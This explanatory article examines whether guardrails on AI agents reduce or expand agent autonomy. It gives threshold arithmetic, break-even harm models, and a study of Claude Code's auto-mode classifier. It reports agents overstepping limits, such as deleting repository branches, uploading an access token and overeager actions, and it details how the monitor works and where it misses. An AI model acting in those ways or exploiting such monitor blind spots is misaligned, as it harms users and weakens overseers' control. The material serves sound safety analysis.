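# Whether AI guardrails replace autonomous agents or make them deployable

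## What guardrails do and why their effect is disputed

An AI guardrail is an automated check, usually itself an AI model, that judges what an AI agent is about to do and can block the action. Ordinary products already use such checks. Google has a separate model vet the actions of the agent in its Chrome browser. OpenAI's *Auto-review* sends some approval requests from Codex, the company's coding agent, to an AI reviewer instead of a person, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar arrangement in a rival product. Hardly anyone objects to fewer accidents, but people disagree about whether good guardrails lead to less autonomous AI than there would otherwise be, or much more.

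### From answering questions to acting

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, with little or no human approval of each one. If asked how to free up disk space, a system that only answers questions lists commands and leaves the reader to decide whether to run them, while an agent runs them itself. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, attributes the difference to a closed loop in which the system observes its surroundings, acts on them, and uses the result to choose its next action. A single call to a language model has no such loop. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) does not count ChatGPT alone as agentic, but does count a system that takes a research question and then finds, filters and summarises the papers by itself.

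Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, treat agency as a matter of degree. It rises with a system's intelligence, with how strongly goals direct its behaviour, and with its affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. A chatbot with a web browser and a credit card is more of an agent than the same chatbot without them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines autonomy, a slightly different property, as how independently an agent acts. A highly autonomous agent decides and executes alone, while one with little autonomy pauses at frequent checkpoints to request approval. A guardrail can take over from the person who would have answered those requests.

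Unsafe behaviour by a chatbot mostly means harmful text, but *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) points out that an agent can leak data, overwrite files or make decisions that nobody authorised. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such episodes. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

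The word "guardrail" also has a use that has little to do with agents, and this causes some confusion. It often means a filter on a chatbot's inputs or outputs, one that refuses, in the example that *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) gives, to provide step-by-step instructions for building a bomb. There the user is the suspect. A guardrail against an agent's own errors usually starts from the opposite presumption, that the user is honest and the agent may get things wrong. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

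- It is overeager, and goes further than the user would approve.
- It makes an honest mistake, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy.
- Someone has planted instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection.
- It is misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic says it does not currently see this in practice.

The list does not include malicious users. Agents also need protection against misuse, perhaps more than chatbots do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same language models do in a chat. But a check that only compares an agent's actions with what the user wants gives little protection when the user asks for something harmful.

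### The probability-and-threshold rule

A guardrail on actions checks each action an agent proposes before the agent can take it. The guardrail estimates the probability that the action would cause harm and compares this estimate with a threshold chosen by its operator. If the estimate is below the threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the guardrail blocks the action or escalates it, which means handing the decision to a human. In *Introducing LawZero*, his announcement of a new non-profit for AI safety research, Bengio states the rule more simply, as rejecting any proposed action that is likely to cause harm.

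In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues want the estimate to come from a Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. They also want the guardrail to first consider the different plausible readings of an instruction such as "do no damage", and then estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of them.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to free up space on a shared disk, and the agent proposes deleting a folder called "old_backup". The folder looks unneeded because of its name and because its contents have not changed for a year, but another program still reads from it. The guardrail estimates a 3 percent chance of harm. The operator has set the threshold at 1 percent, so the guardrail blocks the deletion, even though it would very probably have been harmless.

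Someone who blocks deletions at a 1 percent chance of harm in effect treats one harmful deletion as being as bad as 99 needless interruptions. That threshold is rather lenient if the folder might hold a company's only copy of its accounts, but probably too strict if the disk has a good backup.

What happens after a block varies by product. OpenAI has Codex look for a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. In the invented case, the agent might propose moving the folder to an archive. SecurityWeek reported that Chrome's agent asks for confirmation before it completes a purchase or sends a message. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the guardrail returns a short explanation with each block, and the agent revises its proposal. If no proposal passes within a fixed number of attempts, the task fails.

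The *OSGuard* guardrail also follows the rule only loosely. It is a language model with written instructions that classifies each proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe, without giving a probability. Its implicit threshold depends on the wording of the instructions and the model's behavior, which makes it harder for an operator to determine or adjust.

### Two kinds of error

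A guardrail's miss rate (or false-negative rate) is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Moving the threshold for blocking an action lowers one rate and raises the other.

To see why, imagine 10,000 proposed deletions instead of one. The guardrail estimates the chance of harm at 0.1 percent for 9,000 of them, 0.5 percent for 800, 3 percent for 100 and 34 percent for the last 100. If these estimates are right on average, the four groups contain 9, 4, 3 and 34 harmful deletions, 50 in all, and the other 9,950 deletions are harmless.

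| Threshold | Deletions blocked | Harmful deletions let through (miss rate) | Harmless deletions blocked (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 16 of 50 (32%) | 66 of 9,950 (0.7%) |
| 1% | 200 | 13 of 50 (26%) | 163 of 9,950 (1.6%) |
| 0.3% | 1,000 | 9 of 50 (18%) | 959 of 9,950 (9.6%) |

Lowering the threshold from 1 percent to 0.3 percent makes the guardrail block four more harmful deletions and 796 more harmless ones. It does not make the guardrail any better at distinguishing the two. To reduce both the harmful deletions it misses and the harmless ones it blocks, its developers would have to improve its risk estimates.

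In the middle row, 163 of the 200 blocks are false alarms, even though the false-alarm rate is only 1.6 percent, because harmful deletions are so rare. A user who sees only the blocks will find the guardrail wrong about four times in five, and may well switch it off. OpenAI makes this point about a related tool, an AI model that reviews code. It says defences often fail because they are so impractical that users choose to do without them, and that it accepted a modest loss of recall (a somewhat higher miss rate) to keep the tool usable.

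A threshold can also be too lax to prevent harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tested guardrails in 10,000 episodes of a toy game in which a bad action could kill the agent. Deaths were at or near zero when the threshold was low enough, but at 10 percent the agent died often, even under a "cheating" guardrail that had been given the true probabilities of harm.

### Single actions and whole runs

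Even a guardrail that estimates risk perfectly can let harm through, because small permitted risks add up. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, each with an independent 0.9 percent chance of harm. Each action passes a 1 percent threshold, but the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.991<sup>100</sup>, or about 60 percent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a mathematical paper on the Scientist AI, therefore distinguishes the threshold for each output that the guardrail releases from the threshold for the risk that remains over the whole deployment.

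Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. In an example from *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to someone outside the organisation. Each step is ordinary office work, but together they leak data. An action-level guardrail, which checks each proposed action in isolation, may allow all three. A run-level guardrail checks each action in light of what the agent has already done.

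Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor that records the most sensitive data an agent has touched so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. From 285 recorded runs, they estimated how often an agent in a given state went on to commit a violation within the next few steps. The monitor looks up that probability at each step and intervenes when it exceeds a threshold. On 72 further runs, it missed 2 of the 38 that ended in a violation and raised a false alarm on 4 of the 34 safe ones. A language model that judged one step at a time missed 18 and raised 13 false alarms. With the three most recent actions as additional input, the model missed 16 and raised 16 false alarms.

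The size of that gap is open to some doubt. All the runs came from one underlying model in a simulated environment. More importantly, violations were defined largely by the same sort of rules that drive the monitor, which are based on the tool and file involved and not on what an email says. The language model was therefore scored against a definition already built into the monitor. The underlying point still holds, because a check with no memory cannot detect that an email follows access to a confidential file. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) gives the same reason for judging whole runs in agents that work continuously in the background.

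### Less autonomous AI, or more

One view is that guardrails will come with less use of autonomous agents. If a trustworthy system without goals can answer questions, help with research and check the actions of others, people have less need for agents, and existing agents can do less damage. Bengio and LawZero come closest to holding this view. LawZero describes its alternative as "A scientist, not an agent." Bengio and colleagues ask researchers, developers and policymakers to favour the non-agentic path, and they offer the guardrail for agents that society builds despite the risks.

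Others expect guardrails to bring more autonomous AI. Fear of accidents is one of the main reasons for keeping agents on short tasks and making them stop for approval, so guardrails that ease this fear lead people to run more agents, for longer, with less supervision. A related idea is risk compensation, in which people take more risks because a safeguard makes an activity safer or makes it seem safer. Companies that sell agents tend to expect this greater autonomy and welcome it. Salesforce's *What Are AI Guardrails?* promises that with the right layer of checks "you can give AI systems real authority", though it adds that full autonomy is not the goal. TechRadar's *Agentic AI's crossroads*, an opinion piece, expects good guardrails to separate the firms that reach full autonomy from those that stall in pilot projects, though it also warns that autonomous agents still need some human oversight.

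Bengio's position has elements of both views. The 2025 paper that recommends non-agentic AI also says that guardrails could protect people from unsafe agents by "enabling their safe deployment". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he conceded that agents are what the world is "demanding and building". He said that the next step in his research programme, after the guardrail, is to design an agent with the same kind of safety guarantees.

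## What it means to substitute for agents or to complement them

Economists call one good a substitute for another if people use less of the second when the first gets cheaper or better, and a complement if they use more of the second. For example, cheaper coffee lowers tea sales, and cheaper printers raise ink sales. Economists usually measure this relationship with the cross-price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the use of one good divided by the percentage change in the price of the other. Suppose guardrails became 10 percent cheaper and people ran 5 percent more agents as a result. The elasticity would be 5 divided by −10, or −0.5. Because it is negative, guardrails would be a complement to agents; a positive elasticity would make them a substitute.

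A guardrail is a substitute for agents if its spread lowers the amount of autonomous AI action in the world, and a complement if it raises that amount. The same test works whether the guardrail gets cheaper or better. The fact that agents and guardrails are spreading together isn't enough to show that they are complements, because agents are also becoming more capable and people would probably be running more of them anyway.

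A check on actions is useless without an agent to check, but that does not prove that guardrails and agents are complements. A speed limiter is useless without a lorry, yet a law requiring one in every lorry may reduce the distance that lorries drive.

A related idea is the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient use of coal led Britain to burn more of it. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) applies this to automated checking. It hypothesises that organisations will use more machine evaluation in total once it becomes cheap and fast enough, provided that they have a lot of unmet demand for it and that other costs don't dominate. The paper warns against treating this as a law, and allows that routine checks could become abundant while high-stakes ones stay scarce. The hypothesis is about the number of checks, which could grow without changing total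 agency, for example if a company ran ten times as many checks on the agents it already has.

### The four parts of total agency

Total agency is the amount of autonomous AI action in the world: the number of agents, how long they run, what they are allowed to access and how rarely a person reviews their actions. These can change while the underlying AI model stays the same. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. For example, a company that installs a guardrail and turns its approvers into observers raises total agency without changing the agent.

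An agent's tools and permissions determine what it can access and change. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools by whether they let an agent read data, reason about it or change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Tools that change something rose from 27 percent of use in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. Stein inferred use from downloads and could not see whether agents called the tools, so the figures are better evidence of what people equip agents to do than of what agents do.

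The components don't always change in the same direction. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Over roughly the same weeks, its longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the longest one in a thousand) became somewhat shorter, after nearly doubling from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in the previous months. The median stretch, about 45 seconds, had hardly changed. With so many more users, total running time probably rose, but someone who worries mainly about agents left alone for an hour would have seen a slight improvement.

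Human review is hard to measure with one number. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and very experienced users in over 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had moved from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when something went wrong.

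So "total agency rose" is clear only if all four components rise or the speaker says how to weigh them. By definition, a guardrail that takes over approvals from a person also raises total agency, because the person reviews less. In that narrow sense, it is a complement. The substantive question is whether people then also run more agents, for longer and with wider access.

### What the guardrail replaces

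The effect of a guardrail depends on what would happen without it. The main possibilities are careful human review, habitual human approval, no check, and no deployment.

If a guardrail replaces a person who carefully reviews every proposed action and refuses the bad ones, total agency goes up, and so does harm unless the guardrail is at least as accurate. But people may not be able to review every action carefully for much longer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long and complex chains of them. It recommends having people make decisions at selected points and requiring fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable.

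Habitual approval is a much weaker check. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action let through about 40 percent of these overreaching actions. In another group, an AI reviewer handled routine actions and escalated the rest. It escalated all seven overreaching actions, but people still approved 46 percent of them.

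Some of the unrequested actions were fairly innocent, so these figures aren't quite miss rates for harm. One was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people in the approve-everything group allowed. Without it, that group's figure falls to 32 percent. People may also have been careless because nothing real was at stake. Still, the design of the approval system clearly mattered, so there is no single human miss rate to compare with a guardrail's. A third group, which wrote standing rules in advance and mostly chose "ask me" as the rule, let through 60 percent.

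If there was no check before, a guardrail can only reduce the harm from a given set of actions. It may also reduce total agency a little at first, since it blocks some things the agent would have done. The guardrail therefore initially looks like a substitute, and becomes a complement only if people use agents more because of the added safety.

The last baseline is a decision not to deploy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that safety concerns grow as people cede control, partly because guardrails stay within a scope that humans have set while an agent can create processes outside it. If an organisation would have followed this advice but changes its mind because of a guardrail, all of its agent activity is new, and so is all the harm that the activity causes. (Whoever would otherwise have done the work makes mistakes too, and a fair comparison would subtract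 those.)

Many organisations will have several baselines at once. A hospital might bar agents from patient records, while its staff approve an agent's changes to the rota without reading them. The same guardrail could then allow the hospital to use agents on patient records and check rota changes better than its staff do now.

### How supervisory AI could displace agents

The guardrail doesn't replace the agent itself in any of these baselines, but supervisory AI could still lead to fewer agents in three ways. A non-agentic system could do the task instead, blocks and delays could make agents less useful, or money and talent could move elsewhere.

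In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) propose speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. They list safety technologies and substitute technologies separately, and the Scientist AI, a non-agentic system, is meant to be both. Bengio and colleagues argue that its probabilistic predictions could be turned into designs for experiments, so it could substitute for an agent trained by reinforcement learning in that task.

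The main objection is that agents would outcompete tools. Gwern gives two reasons in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The first is economic. People usually want a task done more than they want advice on how to do it, just as a driver wants to reach the destination more than to get excellent directions. The second is that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiments to run. Gwern adds that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, since it can choose to only answer questions.

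That last argument compares only performance. It leaves out the chance that an agent does something terrible, which is the reason for preferring a tool, and Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents. The best-known kind of economic estimate has a similar gap. Sytsma's RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025) models one economy that restricts AI to assistive tools and another that lets agents replace human workers and researchers. On average, the economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points faster each year until 2045 (the median is 2.6). Much of this difference comes from the model's assumption that human population growth is a bottleneck only in the economy with tools. The model also assumes that the problem of making agents safe has been solved.

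A good guardrail would help make that assumption true. The case for using tools instead of agents rests on agents being dangerous, so the better the Scientist AI works as a guardrail, the weaker the reason to choose it over an agent.

Blocks and delays could also put people off agents. With a false-alarm rate of 1.6 percent, as in the earlier example of disk clean-ups, a guardrail would interrupt about 80 percent of runs of 100 harmless actions at least once, if the errors are independent. Whether the delay matters again depends on the baseline. Suppose an agent needs 4 seconds per action, a human approver 16 seconds and a guardrail 1 second. The guardrail adds 25 percent to the time per action if there was no check before, but cuts it from 20 seconds to 5 if it replaces the human approver. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, by which the slowest step limits the gain from speeding up the others.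 In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system needs, so improving the algorithm can at most double the system's speed.

Finally, money and talent could move from agents to safer systems. Bengio and colleagues want to steer research and development in this direction, but their aim is not evidence that it will happen. Spending on guardrails need not reduce spending on agents, since a company that sells agents may treat guardrails as part of the cost of the product.

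### Break-even growth

Even if guardrails do raise total agency, total harm can fall. Suppose agents attempt A actions a month, a share p of these is harmful, and the existing check has a miss rate of m<sub>0</sub>. The number of harmful actions that get through is A × p × m<sub>0</sub>. Now a guardrail with miss rate m replaces the check, and activity grows by a factor g. The number becomes g × A × p × m. Dividing the second by the first gives

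harm after ÷ harm before = g × m ÷ m<sub>0</sub>.

The guardrail reduces total harm when g is less than the break-even growth, m<sub>0</sub>/m. Total harm is unchanged when g equals that value and rises when g exceeds it.

In a hypothetical example, an insurer and a retailer each have agents that attempt 100,000 actions a month, 100 of them harmful. Staff approve actions out of habit and miss 40 percent of the harmful ones, so 40 get through at each firm. Both firms then install a guardrail that misses 10 percent, which makes the break-even growth 4. The insurer triples its use of agents, so they attempt 300 harmful actions and 30 get through, 25 percent fewer than before. The retailer expands its use sixfold, and 60 get through, 50 percent more than before. The guardrail complements agents at both firms, but harm increases only at the retailer.

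With the same guardrail, other baselines give very different results. The miss rates here are invented.

| Baseline | Miss rate before | Total agency before any growth | Break-even growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful human review | 5% | Rises, as people review less | 0.5 |
| Habitual human approval | 40% | Rises, as people review less | 4 |
| No check | 100% | Falls slightly, as the guardrail blocks some actions | 10 |
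| No deployment | No agent actions | Zero until deployment starts | None: any harm is new |

If the guardrail replaces careful reviewers, activity would have to halve to keep harm from rising. Activity could grow almost tenfold and harm would still fall if the guardrail replaces nothing.

The factor g includes only growth that the guardrail causes. If a firm would have expanded its use of agents fivefold anyway, and expands it sixfold with the guardrail, g is 1.2 and not 6. Similarly, the baseline miss rate is the rate the firm would have without the guardrail, which can change over time. Claude Code users approve more automatically as they gain experience, so a firm that reviews carefully today might otherwise have almost no check a year from now.

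### Harms the guardrail cannot see

In practice, a guardrail cannot detect some harms, although the discussion so far has assumed that it has a chance to catch every harmful action. Stein gives the example of many financial agents withdrawing money at the same time and causing a bank run, although he regards such dangers as mostly theoretical. Each withdrawal could be what its owner wants, so checking one agent would reveal no reason to block it.

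Let c be the covered share, the part of all harm that the guardrail is in a position to catch, and suppose there was no check before. For each unit of harm, 1 − c remains because the guardrail cannot see it, and c × m remains because the guardrail misses it. Together that is 1 − c(1 − m), so the break-even growth is

1 ÷ (1 − c(1 − m)).

With c = 0.8 and m = 0.1, this comes to 1/0.28, or about 3.6, compared with 10 for full coverage. Even a guardrail that missed nothing within its coverage would only raise the figure to 5. Halving the miss rate to 5 percent gives about 4.2, while extending coverage from 80 to 90 percent gives about 5.3. At these values, developers would gain more from extending coverage than from reducing the miss rate.

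Blind spots matter even more if an earlier check had the same ones. Suppose 20 of the insurer's 100 harmful actions are of a kind that neither the staff nor the guardrail can recognise. Before the guardrail, 32 of the other 80 got through along with these 20, making 52. With the guardrail, the same activity would let through 8 + 20 = 28. The break-even growth is now 52/28, or about 1.9. The insurer has tripled its use of agents, so 84 harmful actions get through each month instead of 52.

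Medical researchers use the same arithmetic for drugs that prevent HIV infection. *Economic evaluation of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis among men-who-have-sex-with-men in England in 2016* considers a drug that is 64 percent effective, leaving 36 percent of the original infections. If people who take it then increase their exposure by 20 percent, the study's arbitrary assumption, infections come to 0.36 × 1.2, or 43.2 percent of the original number. Exposure would have to rise to about 2.8 times its original level to cancel the benefit.

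It also matters whose behaviour changes. *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings*, a review of mathematical models, found that extra risk-taking had only a small effect on the overall benefit if it was confined to circumcised men and their partners, but a substantial one if it spread to the whole adult population. Something similar could happen with agents. Suppose two groups of agents would each cause 50 harms a month without a guardrail, and one group gets a guardrail that misses 10 percent of harms. If only the guarded group triples in number, the total falls from 100 to 65. If the good experience with guarded agents also leads other people to triple their use of unguarded ones, the total rises to 165.

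### When risk falls gradually

A guardrail usually improves by small steps, and people adjust how much they use agents as it does. Let r be the expected harm per unit of deployment, and N(r) the amount of deployment that people choose at that risk. Total harm is

H(r) = N(r) × r.

Total harm, r × N, changes with respect to r at the rate N + r × N′, where N′ is the rate at which deployment changes with risk. This equals N × (1 + ε), where ε = r × N′/N is the elasticity of deployment to risk. It measures the percentage change in deployment for each 1 percent change in risk, and is normally negative because people deploy more when the risk is lower. A safer agent raises total harm only if ε is below −1, meaning that a 1 percent cut in risk increases deployment by more than 1 percent.

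Suppose a better guardrail halves the risk per deployment. If the elasticity of deployment with respect to risk is a constant −0.5, deployment grows by a factor of about 1.4 and total harm falls by 29 percent. At an elasticity of −1.5, deployment grows by a factor of about 2.8, so total harm rises by 41 percent. An increase in deployment therefore doesn't by itself show that a guardrail has backfired.

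We have no reason to expect the elasticity to be constant. A company that won't release an agent until the risk falls below some limit may not react to early improvements, then release it to millions of people after one more. An elasticity measured before the risk reaches that limit would be a poor guide to how the company responds once it does.

### What the formulas leave out

The break-even formula contains no false-alarm rate. A guardrail that blocked everything would have a miss rate of zero and could never fail the test, although nobody would want to use it. False alarms affect the result only indirectly, by making agents less useful and so lowering g.

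The formula also assumes that the share of harmful actions and the average damage stay the same. Both could rise if people give agents harder jobs or wider access because a guardrail is in place, and a more capable agent could also do more damage when it fails. If the average missed action does twice as much damage, the break-even growth halves.

A count of harmful actions leaves out the benefits of using agents. The retailer with 60 harmful actions instead of 40 also gets six times as much work from its agents, and might reasonably think this a good trade, though people outside the firm who bear some of the harm may disagree. Again assuming that the agents are safe, Sytsma estimates that forgoing them until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought safety or other unmodelled benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP.

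Counting harms works least well when a loss is irreversible. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its public programming interface appear to be irreversible, but at 300,000 actions a month that would still be 2,400. If one of the insurer's 30 remaining mistakes destroys the only copy of its customer records, the drop from 40 mistakes to 30 does little to make up for the loss.

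## When a guardrail replaces human approval: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before it edited a file or ran a command. Since August 2026, the default on most plans has been auto mode, in which an AI model answers those requests instead. Anthropic has published error rates for the model and for people, and some figures on how much more the agent now gets done, so auto mode is one of the few guardrails where the break-even formula can be tried on real data. But nearly all of that data comes from Anthropic, which sells the product.

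### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

A permission prompt shows the user an action the agent is about to take and waits for a yes or no. Claude Code's old default was to show one for every file change and shell command, a line of text that can make a computer do almost anything, from listing files to erasing them. This can mean hundreds of decisions in a working day, and people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93 percent of prompts. By August its figure was 97 percent.

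Attentive users could also produce an approval rate that high, since they would approve 99 percent of requests if 99 percent were harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that most prompts are probably for routine commands, but reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval and only 3 percent of individual permission requests. That comparison is also a little unfair, because users may reject a plan simply because they want a different design.

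The ways users avoid the prompts are better evidence. They can write allow rules, which approve a type of command in advance, or start Claude Code in a bypass mode that switches off nearly all checks. According to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are so broad that they let the agent run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62 percent of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

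Outside researchers have found similar habits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them the user had auto-approved the agent's actions, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without making clear what it would do to the files. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The sample wasn't representative, and the developers reported their own behaviour.

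*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) instead used records to follow 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into comments fell by 22 percent. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the same period, so standards hadn't just fallen for all code. Reviewing finished code is a different task from answering permission prompts, but the drift towards approval looks much the same.

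### From research preview to default

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described it as a middle path between constant prompts and no checks, but still recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake can do little damage. All users could turn on auto mode from 10 July. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it would become the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans a week later. Hall's *PSA* (2026), a 9to5Mac news item, confirmed the change on 14 August.

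At first, enterprise customers and those who use Claude through a cloud provider had to opt in. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, but scripted runs and sessions at organisations with special settings for health data still started with manual approval. On 22 October, Anthropic had already announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, extending it well beyond programming.

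In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was meant mainly for users who would otherwise skip permissions altogether. But the August default leaves many of those users where they were. Sessions started with the bypass option still bypass the checks, and users who saved a different default are asked at most once whether to switch. The new default automatically moves people who had never changed the setting and so still got permission prompts. For them, auto mode replaces human approval, however effective that was in each case.

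### How the classifier decides

Auto mode's guardrail is a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action it checks. The agent can usually read files and edit those in its project folder without this check, because developers can inspect and reverse such edits later with version control. The user's own narrow rules also apply before the classifier does. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules while it is on, which restores a check that some users had removed.

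Most other actions, including most shell commands and changes outside the project, go through up to two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no and is told to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action goes ahead. If not, the model reviews the same material in a second stage, reasoning step by step before it decides. The first stage takes little enough compute to run on all of these actions and keeps misses low, and the second removes most of the false alarms.

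The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's actions and the project's file of standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages that the agent has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that an agent couldn't argue its way to an approval, and the contents so that hostile text on a web page couldn't influence the verdict. When the company tried including both, the classifier did worse on its test set of overeager actions. The drawback is that the classifier can't always tell where a detail came from. If an agent wants to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have looked it up or invented it. (A separate check scans what the agent reads and warns it about text that looks like planted instructions.)

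The classifier's instructions tell it to evaluate what an action would do, not just how the command is worded. They list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, with a few exceptions for harmless cases. They also tell it to check whether the user approved the particular action, which is stricter than checking whether the action relates to the task. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this because the job might belong to someone else. Like the *OSGuard* guardrail, the classifier returns a verdict without a probability, so its threshold is implicit.

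When auto mode blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code returns to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In the design Yan tested, the AI reviewer left the final decision to people, who approved almost half of the overreaching actions. Auto mode instead sends most blocks back to the agent, so a user's habit of clicking yes can't undo them, although the user can still explicitly approve a blocked action afterwards.

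### The first evaluation

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which an agent had been overeager, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data out of an organisation.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
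| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms to about a twentieth but makes misses on real overeager actions about two and a half times as common. Without it, auto mode would hardly be usable. If errors are independent, a run of 100 harmless actions would almost certainly be blocked at least once at a false-alarm rate of 8.5 percent. At 0.4 percent, the chance is 1 − 0.996<sup>100</sup>, or about 33 percent, and the agent can often find another way to continue.

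Anthropic calls the 17 percent "the honest number". It rests on about nine misses, so sampling error alone makes anything from roughly 9 to 30 percent plausible. The actions in the set were ones that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The set also can't show how auto mode compares with people, since some actions are in it because people caught them.

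In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. The company tried to fix this with better instructions but found none whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks. It wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Anthropic still warns in its current documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

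### The tester study and the flagged sessions

By August Anthropic was making the stronger claim that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user who clicks through prompts. The main evidence is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research company. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what was being evaluated. While each tester worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

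The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Those 6 were about 5 percent of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding a tired human approver to auto mode would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to only 89.6 percent.

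The testers did far worse than the people in Yan's experiment, who blocked about 60 percent of overreaching actions when they had to approve every action. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions of everyday actions, many of which went beyond the request. Anthropic's testers saw technical commands, only one of which was dangerous, often after a long series of harmless ones. Their situation was closer to daily work with a coding agent, but they were paid to finish a task in a made-up environment and had little reason to protect it. A developer whose own database is at stake might read more carefully.

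Anthropic's second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. An AI model graded each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm means harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of flagged auto-mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level the company tested.

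### What other tests found

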